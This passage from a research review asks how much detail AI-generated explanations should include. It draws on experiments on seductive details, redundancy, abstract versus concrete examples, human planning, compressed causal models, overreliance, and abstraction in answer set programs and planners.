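Tislar and Steelman directly compared interesting and dull irrelevant detail by adding about 460 words of one or the other to a 987-word lesson on plate tectonics. They matched the two versions for reading level and gave half of their 132 students a list of learning objectives. Their analysis left out 22 students who had already studied the subject.

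Among students who had the objectives, those who read interesting details scored 8.8 out of 10 on the main content, compared with 9.6 for those who read dull details and 9.4 for those who read none. Dull details did not significantly lower scores on either test. Without the objectives, students who read dull details did better on transfer than those who read none (4.4 against 3.7 out of 5, p = 0.04). This difference may well be due to chance, because the groups had only 16 to 22 people and the researchers made many comparisons. The researchers had also expected the objectives to protect students from interesting details, but those details lowered scores only when students had the objectives.

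These results are a reason not to apply the pooled effects directly to rule traces. But the students did not have to work out which facts in the lesson were conditions of a rule. In a rule trace, a dull detail can mislead a reader because it looks like a condition.

Most studies of seductive details lasted only 6 to 12 minutes, according to Washington State University, while a typical class lasts 55. Those sessions were about as short as an experiment on explanations, so length is less of a problem when applying the findings to explanations than when applying them to whole lessons. But even the coral text had far more material to connect than a list of six conditions.

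### When help becomes a burden

Information can be relevant to a conclusion but useless to a particular reader. The redundancy effect is the finding that people learn less when a lesson includes information they don't need, such as text that repeats what a clear diagram already shows. According to cognitive load theory, this happens because it takes effort to read the text and find that it adds nothing.

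Trypke, Stebner and Wirth (2023), in *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, reviewed 63 studies of the effect and found mixed results. In several studies, people learned more from a diagram alone than from the diagram with a written description. In others, the extra material helped, for instance when it drew attention to an important part of a picture.

One set of experiments in the review, by Torcasio and Sweller, compared pictures that illustrated a text with pictures unrelated to it. Children learning to read did worse with the illustrations than with the text alone. Unrelated pictures made no significant difference, perhaps because the children could ignore them. In other studies, people became better at ignoring irrelevant words or pictures as they gained experience with a task. Someone who reads similar rule traces every day might also learn which lines to skip, but a participant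 who sees two examples has little chance to do so.

Whether information is redundant also depends on what the reader knows. In an experiment that Trypke and colleagues describe, beginners learned more from a diagram with a spoken explanation than from the diagram alone. After further training, they learned more from the diagram alone. This is the expertise reversal effect, in which material that helps a novice can hold back someone more experienced. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* cites similar results from several studies of reading, in which readers who knew little about a subject understood an elaborated text better, and knowledgeable readers understood a leaner one better.

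The reversal does not always occur. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports a statistics experiment with 93 students, some of whom the researchers made "experts" by giving them a fuller introduction. Expertise affected whether explanations helped with transfer, but not whether they helped with retention. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* notes contradictory findings, including a study in which solved examples were particularly effective for students who already knew more, perhaps because such students find it easier to pick out what matters.

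These results make it hard to choose a single explanation for everyone. The line "tetracycline settles in growing bones" would teach a medical student why the rule about young children exists, but a specialist already knows it. An average score can also hide opposite effects on the two groups. If adding the line raised novices' accuracy by 10 points and lowered experts' by 10, the average in an experiment with equal numbers of each would not change.

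The abstraction experiments couldn't detect an expertise reversal because the researchers made up the rules about flowers and cacti, so every participant was a novice. The results may not apply to a doctor reading about a familiar drug.

An explanation can leave out some details whatever the reader's expertise. For example, neither a botanist nor a beginner needs the line about spines to judge a cactus. But the explanation can safely leave out the spiky leaves only if readers already know that every flower on the list has them.

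### Abstract symbols or cups of water?

A dispute in mathematics teaching concerns a stronger kind of abstraction, which replaces familiar objects with arbitrary symbols. In 2008, Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler argued in *The Advantage of Abstract Examples in Learning Math* that students who learn a concept from symbols apply it better elsewhere. Kaminski told Scientific American that concrete examples "present a lot of extraneous information".

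The concept was a group of order three, a system of three elements that combine like 0, 1 and 2 with 3 subtracted from any total of 3 or more. Adding 0 changes nothing, and every element has a partner that brings the total to 0. Some students learned the system with a flag, a square and a circle. Others learned it with measuring cups and had to work out how much liquid was left over. The last column of the table shows how other researchers later changed the cups.

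| Numbers | Original cups | Revised cups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | ⅓ + ⅓ = ⅔ | ⅓ + ⅓ = ⅔ |
| 1 + 2 = 0 | ⅓ + ⅔ = full | ⅓ + ⅔ = empty |
| 2 + 2 = 1 | ⅔ + ⅔ = ⅓ | ⅔ + ⅔ = ⅓ |
| 0 + 0 = 0 | full + full = full | empty + empty = empty |

The experiment had 80 undergraduates in four groups of 20. After a test on what they had learned, they moved on to a supposed children's game with objects such as a vase. The researchers told them that the game had the same structure as the earlier material and gave them four examples, but did not teach them its rules.

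De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, replied that this test favoured students who had learned with symbols, because the objects in the game stood for elements of the system as arbitrarily as the flag and the square did. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with Belgian students and added a concrete transfer test about slices of pizza.

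Trninic, Kapur and Sinha, in *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"*, suspected that the cups themselves misled students. The original version encourages students to think that one third and two thirds make a full cup, as in everyday life, but the system requires 1 and 2 to make 0. The researchers made the empty cup stand for 0, described every task as a children's game, and tested 76 Swiss students, half with symbols and half with cups. Their concrete transfer test used containers of tennis balls.

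The table gives average scores in percent. De Bock and colleagues used separate groups for the two transfer tests, so their study has two learning scores in each row.

| Experiment | Learned with | Learning | Abstract transfer | Concrete transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminski and colleagues | Symbols | 80 | 76 | – |
| | Cups | 76 | 44 | – |
| De Bock and colleagues | Symbols | 71, 64 | 75 | 73 |
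| | Cups | 77, 76 | 50 | 84 |
| Trninic and colleagues | Symbols | 70 | 78 | 90 |
| | Revised cups | 95 | 73 | 95 |

De Bock and colleagues reproduced the original result but also found that the advantage reversed on the concrete test. The results still partly favour symbols, because students who learned with them did about equally well on both tests, while the scores of students who learned with cups depended heavily on whether the new task resembled the old one.

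With the revised cups, that weakness nearly disappeared. The two groups no longer differed significantly on abstract transfer (p = 0.84), and students with cups learned the original system much better (p < 0.001). On a further test with a system of five numbers, students with cups scored 78 percent and the other group scored 70 percent, but this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded outliers.

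The earlier experiments also excluded students who scored below chance on the learning test. Trninic and colleagues kept these students in the Swiss experiment, where excluding them would have favoured symbols because only the symbols group had any. But the researchers changed the cups and the stories together, so their experiment can't show which change mattered. A larger experiment might still find a small advantage for either group.

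The original cups most plausibly did harm because they suggested a false rule, much as "few spines" does in the cactus explanation, rather than because they were concrete. This fits the finding that students understood family rules at least as well with "father" and "mother" as with meaningless names.

The mathematics experiments and the abstraction experiments both taught people a small set of rules and then tested them on those rules. But the mathematics experiments required a harder kind of transfer, from cups or symbols to a different set of objects. In the abstraction experiments, participants learned about flowers and then only had to judge more flowers. It is unknown whether removal or clustering would help them recognise the same rule in another setting.

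### From concrete to abstract

Concreteness fading is a proposed middle way between concrete and abstract teaching, in which a teacher begins with something concrete and moves in steps towards an abstract form. For example, a lesson on equality might start with a balance scale and end with an equation. *Making "Concreteness Fading" More Concrete as a Theory of Instruction* uses these two representations to contrast the two approaches.

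Learning and the Brain's *Concrete + Abstract = Math Learning* summarises a 2015 experiment with children by Fyfe, McNeil and Borjas. Children who worked only with abstract material did worse on the early practice problems, and those who worked only with concrete material had the lowest transfer scores. The group whose lessons moved gradually from concrete to abstract material did well on both.

According to The Psychologist, Kaminski's team had found that students who learned only with symbols outperformed students who received a mix of concrete and abstract examples. Fading could still work, because the mix may have lacked the gradual steps that are supposed to connect the two forms. If the concrete part used the original cups, it would also have started students with the misleading sum.

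A symbolic explanation could fade in a similar way. The first explanation might be that a flower needs water because it lives in water, and the second that a flower needs water because it lives in water or mud. Both abstraction experiments could have tested this sequence, since they included two explained specimens for each rule, but each participant saw the same kind of explanation both times. Fading requires the reader to meet the same rule more than once, so it can't help a patient who asks only once why a program advised against a drug.

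## How much detail is worth its cost to the reader?

A detail is worth keeping in an explanation if it improves the reader's later decisions enough to justify the effort it takes. Whether it does depends partly on what the reader already knows. To apply this test, a designer has to measure both the benefit and the effort. Psychologists have come closest to measuring both in experiments where people choose how much detail to keep in mind.

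### Planning with a simplified maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked people to move a dot across an 11-by-11 grid to a goal, around seven blue obstacles. They propose that people plan with a simplified maze that contains only some of the obstacles. The best simplification is the one with the highest value:

value of a representation = usefulness of the resulting plan − complexity cost

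In symbols, VOR(c) = U(π(c)) − C(c), where c is the set of obstacles a person keeps in mind and π(c) is the best plan for a maze with only those obstacles. U is how well that plan works in the real maze, which has all seven obstacles. The complexity cost, C(c), is the number of obstacles in c.

Each step through the maze carries a one-point penalty, as does each obstacle kept in mind. An obstacle is therefore worth considering only if ignoring it would add more than one step to the journey. An obstacle across the obvious route easily meets this condition, but one in a far corner usually doesn't.

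Each of the seven obstacles can be kept or left out, which gives 2⁷ = 128 simplified mazes. The researchers' program planned a route for each one, scored the route in the real maze, and subtracted a penalty for the effort of keeping the included obstacles in mind. From these values it calculated the probability that a person would keep each obstacle in mind.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. People were generally more aware of the obstacles to which the model gave more weight (p < 0.001). In a later experiment, 78 people had to remember which of two places had contained an obstacle. Some of these obstacles were important for choosing a route but far from the best path, and the model still predicted what people remembered.

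The researchers ran two control experiments to test whether people simply remember whatever they look at or pass. In one, 88 people saw the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. In the other, 80 people followed "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. The model explained differences in the planners' memory that neither control could account for. It also predicted which obstacles people would uncover when they had to point at each one with the mouse to see it.

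These results show that people pay more attention to details that affect their plans. They don't show how much effort a detail takes to process, because the researchers chose a penalty of one point per obstacle instead of measuring the effort. The researchers also didn't test whether people plan better when someone else removes the irrelevant obstacles, as an abstracted explanation would.

### The cost of finding out what to ignore

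The formula leaves out the work of choosing a simplification. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that calculating the exact value of a simplified maze requires considering the full maze. Finding the best simplification can therefore take more effort than using every detail. Ho and colleagues had claimed only that the results resemble what comparing all 128 mazes would give, not that people make that comparison.

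Chen and colleagues propose that people add details as they need them. A person starts with an almost empty mental maze, imagines following a route and checks the next square. If an obstacle is in the way, they add it to the mental maze and plan a new route. They gradually forget obstacles they haven't used for a while.

In the memory experiment, this model predicted people's answers only slightly better than the original did (a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.93). It was much better at predicting which obstacles people would uncover with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the original.

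The clearest test used a different task, in which people predicted which of five buckets a ball would fall into after bouncing off some obstacles. The ball was sure to hit some obstacles that didn't affect which bucket it landed in. Other obstacles had a large effect, but the ball hit them in only about half of the simulations. People better remembered the obstacles the ball was sure to hit. The new model predicted this pattern (a correlation of 0.84), while the original predicted the opposite (−0.65).

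So people seem to remember what they used to reach an answer, even if it didn't affect the answer. A default explanation similarly lists every condition the program checked, including unnecessary ones. Readers may not discard these by themselves, although remembering obstacles on a screen is quite different from remembering rules.

Removing irrelevant details in advance could save readers this work. A computer can check once, for all readers, whether a detail matters for a list of cases.

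People also can't always ignore an irrelevant detail when it is close to a relevant one. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports a reanalysis of two of the maze experiments and a new experiment with 35 people. Participants were more aware of irrelevant obstacles next to relevant ones than the original model predicted. They also solved mazes faster when their awareness was further from the model's ideal (p < 0.001). The layout may explain this, since people were faster when the relevant obstacles were all on one side. Even so, the simplification with the highest calculated value was not necessarily the quickest to use.

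People also differed in how much nearby obstacles affected them, so a single penalty per detail won't suit everyone. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the original model in reverse to infer from a person's behaviour which details, such as ice, they tend to overlook. An explanation could then mention those details and leave out others the person already considers.

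### When people accept a less precise cause

In the mazes, people could leave out many obstacles without making their route any worse, but in other cases leaving out a detail makes predictions slightly less accurate. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) tested how much accuracy people will give up for a simpler causal claim in *Building compressed causal models of the world*.

They measured the loss in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The information that a cause C carries about an effect E is

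I(C, E) = Σ q(c) p(e | c) log₂[p(e | c) ÷ p(e)]

The sum covers every value c of the cause and e of the effect. Here q(c) is how often someone sets the cause to c, p(e | c) is the probability of e when they do, and p(e) is the overall probability of e. The information loss is I for the detailed cause minus I for the simpler one.

One example was the Bricofly, an imaginary insect that often develops blue wings if its larvae grow up in a warm tank. Participants saw how often this happened in warm and cold tanks, both humid and dry. In cold tanks, only 1 percent of the insects developed blue wings. Participants then rated claims such as "raising Bricofly larvae in a warm tank causes them to develop blue wings" and a version that said "warm, humid tank" instead.

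| Experiment | Blue wings in warm, humid tank | Blue wings in warm, dry tank | Information lost by omitting humidity | People who rated the shorter claim higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (450 people) | 70% | 70% | 0 bits | 36% |
| | 85% | 70% | 0.01 bits | 21% |
| | 98% | 70% | 0.06 bits | 10% |
| Second (483 people) | 55% | 55% | 0 bits | 39% |
| | 85% | 55% | 0.04 bits | 10% |
| | 98% | 55% | 0.11 bits | 2% |

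When humidity made no difference, people rated the shorter claim higher on average. The ratings were about equal when the loss was 0.01 bits, and people preferred the longer claim when the loss was larger.

An information loss of zero resembles a safe abstraction in answer set programming, because the simpler description predicts the outcome just as well. Information loss can also distinguish small differences from large ones, which the pass-or-fail logical test cannot do.

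Participants may have preferred the shorter claim because the longer one was misleading, not because they valued brevity. If humidity has no effect, "a warm, humid tank" wrongly suggests that a dry one wouldn't work, much as "few spines" misleads readers of the cactus explanation. Only a minority rated the shorter claim strictly higher, even when it left out nothing relevant.

Kinney and Lombrozo also compared making a cause less precise, which resembles clustering, with leaving out a background condition, which resembles removal. They found no consistent difference. In the first two experiments, however, the two versions were almost the same, since one omitted that the tank was humid and the other that someone had sprayed the larvae with water. A third experiment, with 458 people, used a better example of clustering, in which "moderate temperature" covered both moderately cold and moderately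 warm tanks. The two types of simplification differed in one of its three scenarios (p = 0.006), which the researchers attribute to chance. Because participants only rated claims, these results don't contradict the suggestion from the abstraction experiments that clustering and removal help in different ways.

### When the lost information affects a decision

A detail can improve a prediction without affecting what anyone should do. Kinney and Lombrozo's example is a pharmacy employee who chooses which headache medicines to stock. An ingredient called Reptol comes in two types. Type 1 helps 85 or 98 percent of patients, depending on the version, and Type 2 helps 70 percent. If the manager wants every medicine that helps at least half of patients, the employee should stock both types and only needs to know that Reptol reduces headaches. If the manager requires 80 percent, the employee needs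 to know which type a medicine contains.

The value of a piece of information is the expected payoff from the best decision with it, minus the expected payoff from the best decision without it. The value lost by simplifying is then

value lost = value of the detailed information − value of the simpler information

This value is zero with the 50 percent requirement, even though the claim about Reptol loses information, but it is positive with the 80 percent requirement.

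The 372 people in the main analysis clearly preferred the claim about Type 1 when the type affected the decision (p < 0.001). When it didn't, they rated the general claim and the claim about Type 1 about equally, with no significant preference for the general claim even though it was shorter and sufficient. The researchers had excluded another 408 people who failed comprehension checks, but including everyone gave broadly similar results.

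In the next experiment, 400 people wrote down what they had learned. They were more likely to distinguish the types when the distinction affected their decision (p = 0.023). The amount of information lost had no significant effect. Knowing what readers need to decide may therefore help a designer more than knowing how many bits an abstraction loses.

The last experiment gave detail an explicit price. In a role-playing game, 202 people saw the healing strengths of three mushrooms and two flowers, then bought a note card to use later. The shorter card cost 100 gold coins and showed only that mushrooms were stronger than flowers. The longer card cost either 100 or 120 coins and ranked all five remedies.

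When the prices were equal, a large majority chose the longer card, so they don't seem to have minded the extra text. Fewer people chose it when it cost 20 coins more (p < 0.001). People were also more willing to choose it when the mushrooms differed greatly in strength than when they were nearly the same (p = 0.001). But in another version of the experiment, with 182 people, price still had an effect, while the information lost had no significant effect.

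The experiment shows that people will give up detail to save coins, but not how much effort the longer card took to read. Detail can also show something about the person who included it. In *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, Kinney and Lombrozo suggest that someone who says "living in an affluent neighborhood with many families with children" increases bicycle purchases may reveal that affluence matters to them. An unnecessary condition in an explanation could give a similar impression of what a program's designers consider important.

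### Should the explanation mention spiky leaves?

Under the flower rule, a flower has a scent only if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a large head. This rule shows how to compare the value of a detail with the effort it requires from the reader. Using invented numbers, suppose that judging every flower correctly is worth 1 and that the reader's effort on each condition subtracts 0.02. Suppose also that readers always correctly apply the rule they have learned.

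If the explanation leaves out "spiky", readers wrongly predict a scent for flowers that meet every other condition but lack spikes. Their accuracy falls by the share of such flowers among those they will encounter.

| Rule | Share of flowers without spikes that otherwise qualify | Accuracy | Cost of conditions | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "spiky" | Any | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Without "spiky" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
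| Without "spiky" | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Without "spiky" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.91 |

Dropping the condition gains 0.02 if the share is zero and loses 0.03 if the share is 0.05. It breaks even when the share is 0.02, the same as the penalty for one condition.

If the reader will meet only flowers from the list χ, the share of exceptions is zero, and dropping a χ-irrelevant condition is worthwhile however little effort it saves. If all twelve possible flowers were equally common, two of them would be exceptions, and dropping the condition would lose about 0.15. The choice therefore depends on how often the reader will meet exceptions, which the program can't work out from its rules.

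The break-even share would fall to 0.002 if a mistake were ten times as serious, and rise to 0.03 if the shorter rule also prevented careless mistakes on 1 percent of flowers. The second case is realistic because participants in the 2026 abstraction experiment made many errors with rules that were correct for every test case.

Judging conditions one at a time can also be misleading. Suppose that flowers have spiky leaves exactly when they have large heads. Either condition could be dropped without causing errors, but dropping both would imply that every flower that needs water has a scent. A designer should therefore compare whole explanations, as Ho and colleagues did with their 128 mazes.

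### Do readers make the effort?

A reader can avoid the effort of following an explanation by accepting the conclusion without checking it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested when people do this. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right.

Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only its suggested exit, while others also saw an explanation that showed the path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so a careful reader could always find the mistake. Overreliance was the percentage of wrong suggestions participants accepted.

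| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether the path was highlighted | Highlighting reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 340, half from Study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions | Less overreliance with the highlighted path |
| 3 | 286, most from Studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the mistake was | Least overreliance when the mistake was most obvious |
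| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |

In the smallest mazes, of 10 by 10 squares, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the explanation saved them little work. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, following a highlighted path was much easier than searching for one. The researchers had also expected a benefit at 25 by 25 squares, but they didn't find one.

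The written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", described the same path as the highlighting, but people who received them relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who received no explanation. Highlighting made checking easier without removing any steps, so the amount of detail alone is not enough to predict how hard an explanation is to check.

Some people may have tried to follow the written directions and lost their place, so these results don't prove that people chose to skip them. The bonus experiment is better evidence of a choice, because a larger reward reduced overreliance even though the mazes and explanations were just as difficult.

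In the third study, 15 people saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and they accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Each person faced about three, so the result covers only about 45 decisions. It still shows that people can reject bad advice when the mistake is easy to spot.

A shorter explanation isn't necessarily easier to check. A summary with only the first and last few steps of a path would be quicker to read but could leave out the wall crossing. The experiments with apartment prices and lung cases also suggest that people can need different information to apply a rule than to find an error in it.

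The maze explanations were also unusually helpful, because they always exposed the AI's mistakes. The participants were online workers with little at stake. A doctor has more reason to check, though they may also get an explanation that sounds convincing but is wrong.

### Can time, effort and accuracy share a scale?

In a fifth study, with 76 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to put a price on effort. Participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the second payment to find the amount at which both options seemed equally good. The number of credits a person would give up for the explanation measured how much they valued it.

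People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in a medium maze than in an easy one. They gave up about 19 more credits (roughly 2 cents) for a highlighted path than for written directions. The exact amounts are uncertain. The researchers say that the payment fell whenever someone chose the explanation, but their published formula would raise it after someone chose the explanation twice in a row.

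Prices like these reflect time, effort and the hope of a correct answer. They also reflect what people expect to gain from an explanation, which may differ from what they actually gain. Someone who enjoys irrelevant neuroscience might pay for an explanation that contains it but make no better decisions afterwards.

The alternative is to measure accuracy, time and effort separately. Accuracy and time have natural units, though an extra second matters more in an emergency than in a classroom. Effort is harder to measure because a rating from 1 to 9 has no fixed relationship to seconds or errors, and the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 7 to 8.

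Chen and colleagues compared planning methods on 40 computer-generated mazes. They penalized computation and the number of obstacles kept in mind separately, and varied the weight of each penalty. Adding obstacles as needed was best for most weights, which makes the result more useful than a ranking based on a single guess at the weights. Including every obstacle from the start was better when the penalty was high for computation and low for memory.

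In the 2026 abstraction experiment, people whose explanations combined clustering with removal were faster and more accurate than people with the default explanation. If that result holds up, the abstracted version is better however a designer weighs speed against accuracy, at least for decisions made after reading.

When the measures conflict, a designer can calculate how bad an error would have to be for two explanations to be equally good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shorter explanation saves 10 seconds per decision but causes one extra error in every 100 decisions. It saves 1,000 seconds for each extra error, so it is worth using only if avoiding an error is worth less than about 17 minutes of the reader's time. This trade-off may be acceptable for a gardener who wants scented flowers, but not for a doctor deciding whether a child can take tetracycline.

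## How should an AI system decide what to leave out of an explanation?

An AI system that shortens explanations needs a standard for what to keep. In answer set programming, the shorter program must give the right answers on a chosen set of cases. Planning systems usually start from what the user asked and already knows. Both approaches have mathematical guarantees about the program, but there is much less evidence on whether the results help readers.

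### From a list of cases to a shorter explanation

The procedure for answer set programs starts with choosing χ, the list of cases. This was easy in the 2026 experiment, because Saribatur and colleagues had designed every specimen participants would see. Elsewhere, a developer would have to compile the list from past records or think up likely cases.

The next step is to find a mapping. Saribatur, in *Towards Comprehensible ASP Reasoning by Means of Abstraction*, describes tools that start with a very coarse abstraction and restore details whenever it produces a spurious answer. Those tools don't work from a list of cases, but a similar loop would find the mapping for the three spiky flowers in the earlier example:

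| Round | What the program leaves out | Flowers it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spikes, head size and habitat | The small-headed flower and the flower in sand, both of which it gives a scent |
| 2 | Spikes and habitat | The flower in sand |
| 3 | Spikes, and the difference between water and mud | None |

This takes only three rounds, but the order matters. Restoring the spikes in round 2 would have corrected nothing, because all three flowers have them.

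Saribatur's team compared its tool's automatic abstractions with human judgment on grids in which some cells could not be reached. Ten participants marked the area that showed why those cells were unreachable. The tool zoomed in on parts of the grid much as people did, but people disagreed about what counts as a reason, with some marking the obstacles and others the unreachable cells. Nobody had to use the tool's abstractions, so the study doesn't show whether the abstractions help.

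Once the mapping passes the check, xclingo prints an explanation from the shortened program. Programmers can attach a sentence to each rule, and Eiter and colleagues recommend doing so for readers who don't know the rule language. After clustering, someone has to write a sentence for the new condition, such as "lives in water or mud".

Clustering can also reduce the number of explanations. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023) describes the method behind xclingo, in which an explanation uses exactly one rule to derive each conclusion. A flower recorded as living in both water and mud therefore has two explanations for needing water, and clustering merges them into one. But xclingo can explain only what is in the answer set, so it cannot explain why a flower has no scent.

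### When a deployed system meets a new case

Suppose a clinic for adults uses a program that recommends tetracycline only if the patient is at least eight years old. Every patient in the clinic's records meets this condition, so it is χ-irrelevant and the explanations omit it. If the clinic then admits a six-year-old, the original program still doesn't recommend the drug, but the shortened program does, so the shortened program can't explain the original's decision.

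A system can detect this by running both programs on each new case and comparing their answers. If the answers differ, it can print the full explanation, add the case to χ and look for a new mapping. Saribatur and Eiter warn that checking an abstract answer against the original program takes a lot of computation. But a deployed system already has to solve the original program to reach its decision, so the comparison adds little work if that program always has a single answer set.

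The comparison doesn't protect a reader who has already learned the shorter rule. A doctor who has read a hundred explanations without the age condition may apply the rule to a child when working without the program. The explanation should therefore include its scope, for example "for patients aged eight or over". This offsets some of the shortening, though one statement can cover many explanations.

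Knorr and colleagues propose that a developer restrict the kinds of facts the program will receive, rather than list cases. They also provide a method for computing the shorter program that keeps the original rules as far as possible. Their guarantee covers combinations of facts that nobody foresaw. Under it, the clinic could not drop the age condition, which is an advantage if a child might arrive.

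### Fitting a plan's explanation to what the user knows

A robot's plan may look wrong to someone who doesn't know everything the robot takes into account. Model reconciliation treats this as a difference between the robot's model of the task and the user's. The system looks for a small set of corrections to the user's model that makes the plan look reasonable. This normally requires knowing what the user believes.

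*Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) relaxes this requirement. It assumes that the user's model is the robot's model with some facts missing, and uses the user's question to work out which ones. In one example, a Mars rover plans to return to its lander before it collects a rock, and the user asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The user's alternative plan is called a foil.

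The foil must work in the user's model, or the user wouldn't have suggested it. So the system starts with the simplest versions of the task in which the foil works, then restores missing facts until the foil fails. Here it only has to restore the fact that the rover needs a battery level above 75 percent to collect rock. The explanation mentions the battery and the recharging station but not the rover's storage or solar panels. If an engineer instead suggested charging from the solar panels on the way, the system would explain that the panels are not active.

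The system doesn't need to know exactly how much the user knows. Restoring a fact only adds conditions to the task, so an explanation that rules out the foil for the least informed user also rules it out for anyone who knows more. The explanations can be short. In tests on rover problems with one foil, the system needed an average of 3.6 changes to the user's model, compared with 169 to restore every missing detail.

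"Abstraction in Symbolic Explanations: Cognitive Effort and Understanding" reports an experiment in which 28 students played a game where they had to turn on a switch and push a box to a target. The students weren't told what their moves did, but each invalid move produced an explanation. Half saw the complete model of the game, and half saw an abstract version. The students who saw the abstract version finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the others, and reported a lower workload (8.4 against 10.1).

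These differences could be due to chance, since each group had only 14 people and the researchers report averages without significance tests. The study also didn't test the method for choosing details. To keep the waiting time equal, the program picked one of the unmet conditions at random instead of searching for the best explanation.

### Cutting the task down to the question

Another approach simplifies the task as far as possible without losing the answer to the user's question. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) gives the example of a robot chef that can't bake a cake. The robot's full model includes the ways it might slip and the limits on how its arm can move. But the robot has no whisk, so it couldn't make batter even if nothing ever slipped and its arm could move freely. The explanation can therefore leave out slipping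 and arm movements. Leaving out details explains unsolvable answer set programs in the same way.

The method simplifies an explanation by dropping facts, treating uncertain outcomes as certain, replacing the goal with an earlier step towards it, and dropping actions that can't help. The researchers recruited 180 people, 30 for each of six versions of an explanation. Each version explained why a trip to board a flight couldn't take under an hour, and participants then had to say how the traveller could save time. The table excludes people who failed a check question or exceeded the 15-minute limit, and the times cover only those who gave at least one correct answer.

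| Version | Characters | Correct | Average time | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 22 of 27 | 238 s | 85% |
| Uncertain outcomes kept | 1,805 | 23 of 27 | 281 s | 81% |
| Unhelpful actions kept | 2,274 | 24 of 27 | 370 s | 81% |
| Final goal kept | 2,429 | 17 of 24 | 249 s | 67% |
| All facts kept | 3,211 | 20 of 24 | 300 s | 67% |
| No simplification | 4,596 | 18 of 21 | 394 s | 90% |

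People with the fully simplified version were much faster than people with the original (p = 0.0004), but the evidence doesn't support a gain in accuracy. The researchers report a drastic fall in the number of correct answers without simplification, from 22 to 18. However, fewer people remained in that group, and a slightly higher share of them answered correctly (86 percent against 81). Even if everyone excluded counts as wrong, the difference between 60 and 73 percent is not significant with 30 people per group. Satisfaction was highest with the full model, so choosing by ratings would again have meant choosing a slower explanation.

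Length alone doesn't explain the times. The version that kept unhelpful actions and the version that kept the final goal contained the same description of the task, but people took 370 seconds with the first, where some of the actions had nothing to do with the goal, and 249 seconds with the second. They made more mistakes with the second, perhaps because they had to reason through more steps. Readers seem to spend time working out which details don't matter, as they did with the longer decision trees in the checkpoint experiment.

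### How people choose what to mention

A system can also identify what to mention by removing parts of a problem and seeing what changes. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with what people do. In one task, a driver has to deliver cereal to a grocer and meat to a butcher. With a refrigerated truck, the driver can visit the grocer first, and the driving takes 25 minutes. Without refrigeration, the meat has to be delivered first, and the driving takes 35 minutes.

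The researchers score each removal in two ways:

convergence = 1 − (gap between the plans after removal ÷ gap before)

perturbation = change in the original plan's cost ÷ its original cost

If meat never spoiled, both trucks could take the 25-minute route. The 10-minute gap would disappear, so convergence is 1. The original plan would still take 25 minutes, so perturbation is 0. Spoilage therefore explains the whole difference. This reverses the test for irrelevance, because a detail belongs in the explanation if removing it closes the gap.

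Twenty people each explained eight such differences, and 151 of their 160 explanations pointed to something that could be removed in this way. But 48 of the 265 details they mentioned had no effect on the gap. In a task about a satellite, for example, several people blamed the time needed to switch on a second camera, although the satellite could do this while doing something else. A system that imitates human explanations should therefore check that each reason affects the gap before giving it. The study doesn't show whether the explanations would have helped anyone, because no one else had to use them.

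### Forgetting unfamiliar words

A correct explanation may still be useless to someone who doesn't know its vocabulary. In 2023, Vasileiou and Yeoh, in *PLEASE*, proposed removing unfamiliar terms by an operation called forgetting. It combines every statement that establishes a term with every statement that relies on it, then deletes the originals. Take this explanation of why a flower has a scent:

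```
lives in water
has a large head
lives in water                   → needs water
needs water and has a large head → scent
```

Forgetting "needs water" joins the two rules:

```
lives in water
has a large head
lives in water and has a large head → scent
```

Every conclusion that doesn't mention the forgotten term still follows. Forgetting "spiky" is also safe in this sense, because the procedure combines the scent rule with the fact that this flower is spiky. The shorter rule is true of this flower, but a reader who applies it to other flowers makes the same mistake as before.

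Forgetting too many words reduces an explanation to "it has a scent because it has a scent". Vasileiou and Yeoh therefore set a maximum length and stop as soon as the explanation fits. They also keep every word that the user knows. Forgetting a word doesn't always make an explanation shorter. If a program forgot "parent" in the compressed grandparent rules, it would have to list all four combinations of fathers and mothers again.

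In a user study, 120 people read about a robot whose explanation used Greek letters in place of some terms. Different groups learned the meaning of one, two or three letters. Half of each group then received an explanation that used only the vocabulary they knew, and the other half received the default explanation.

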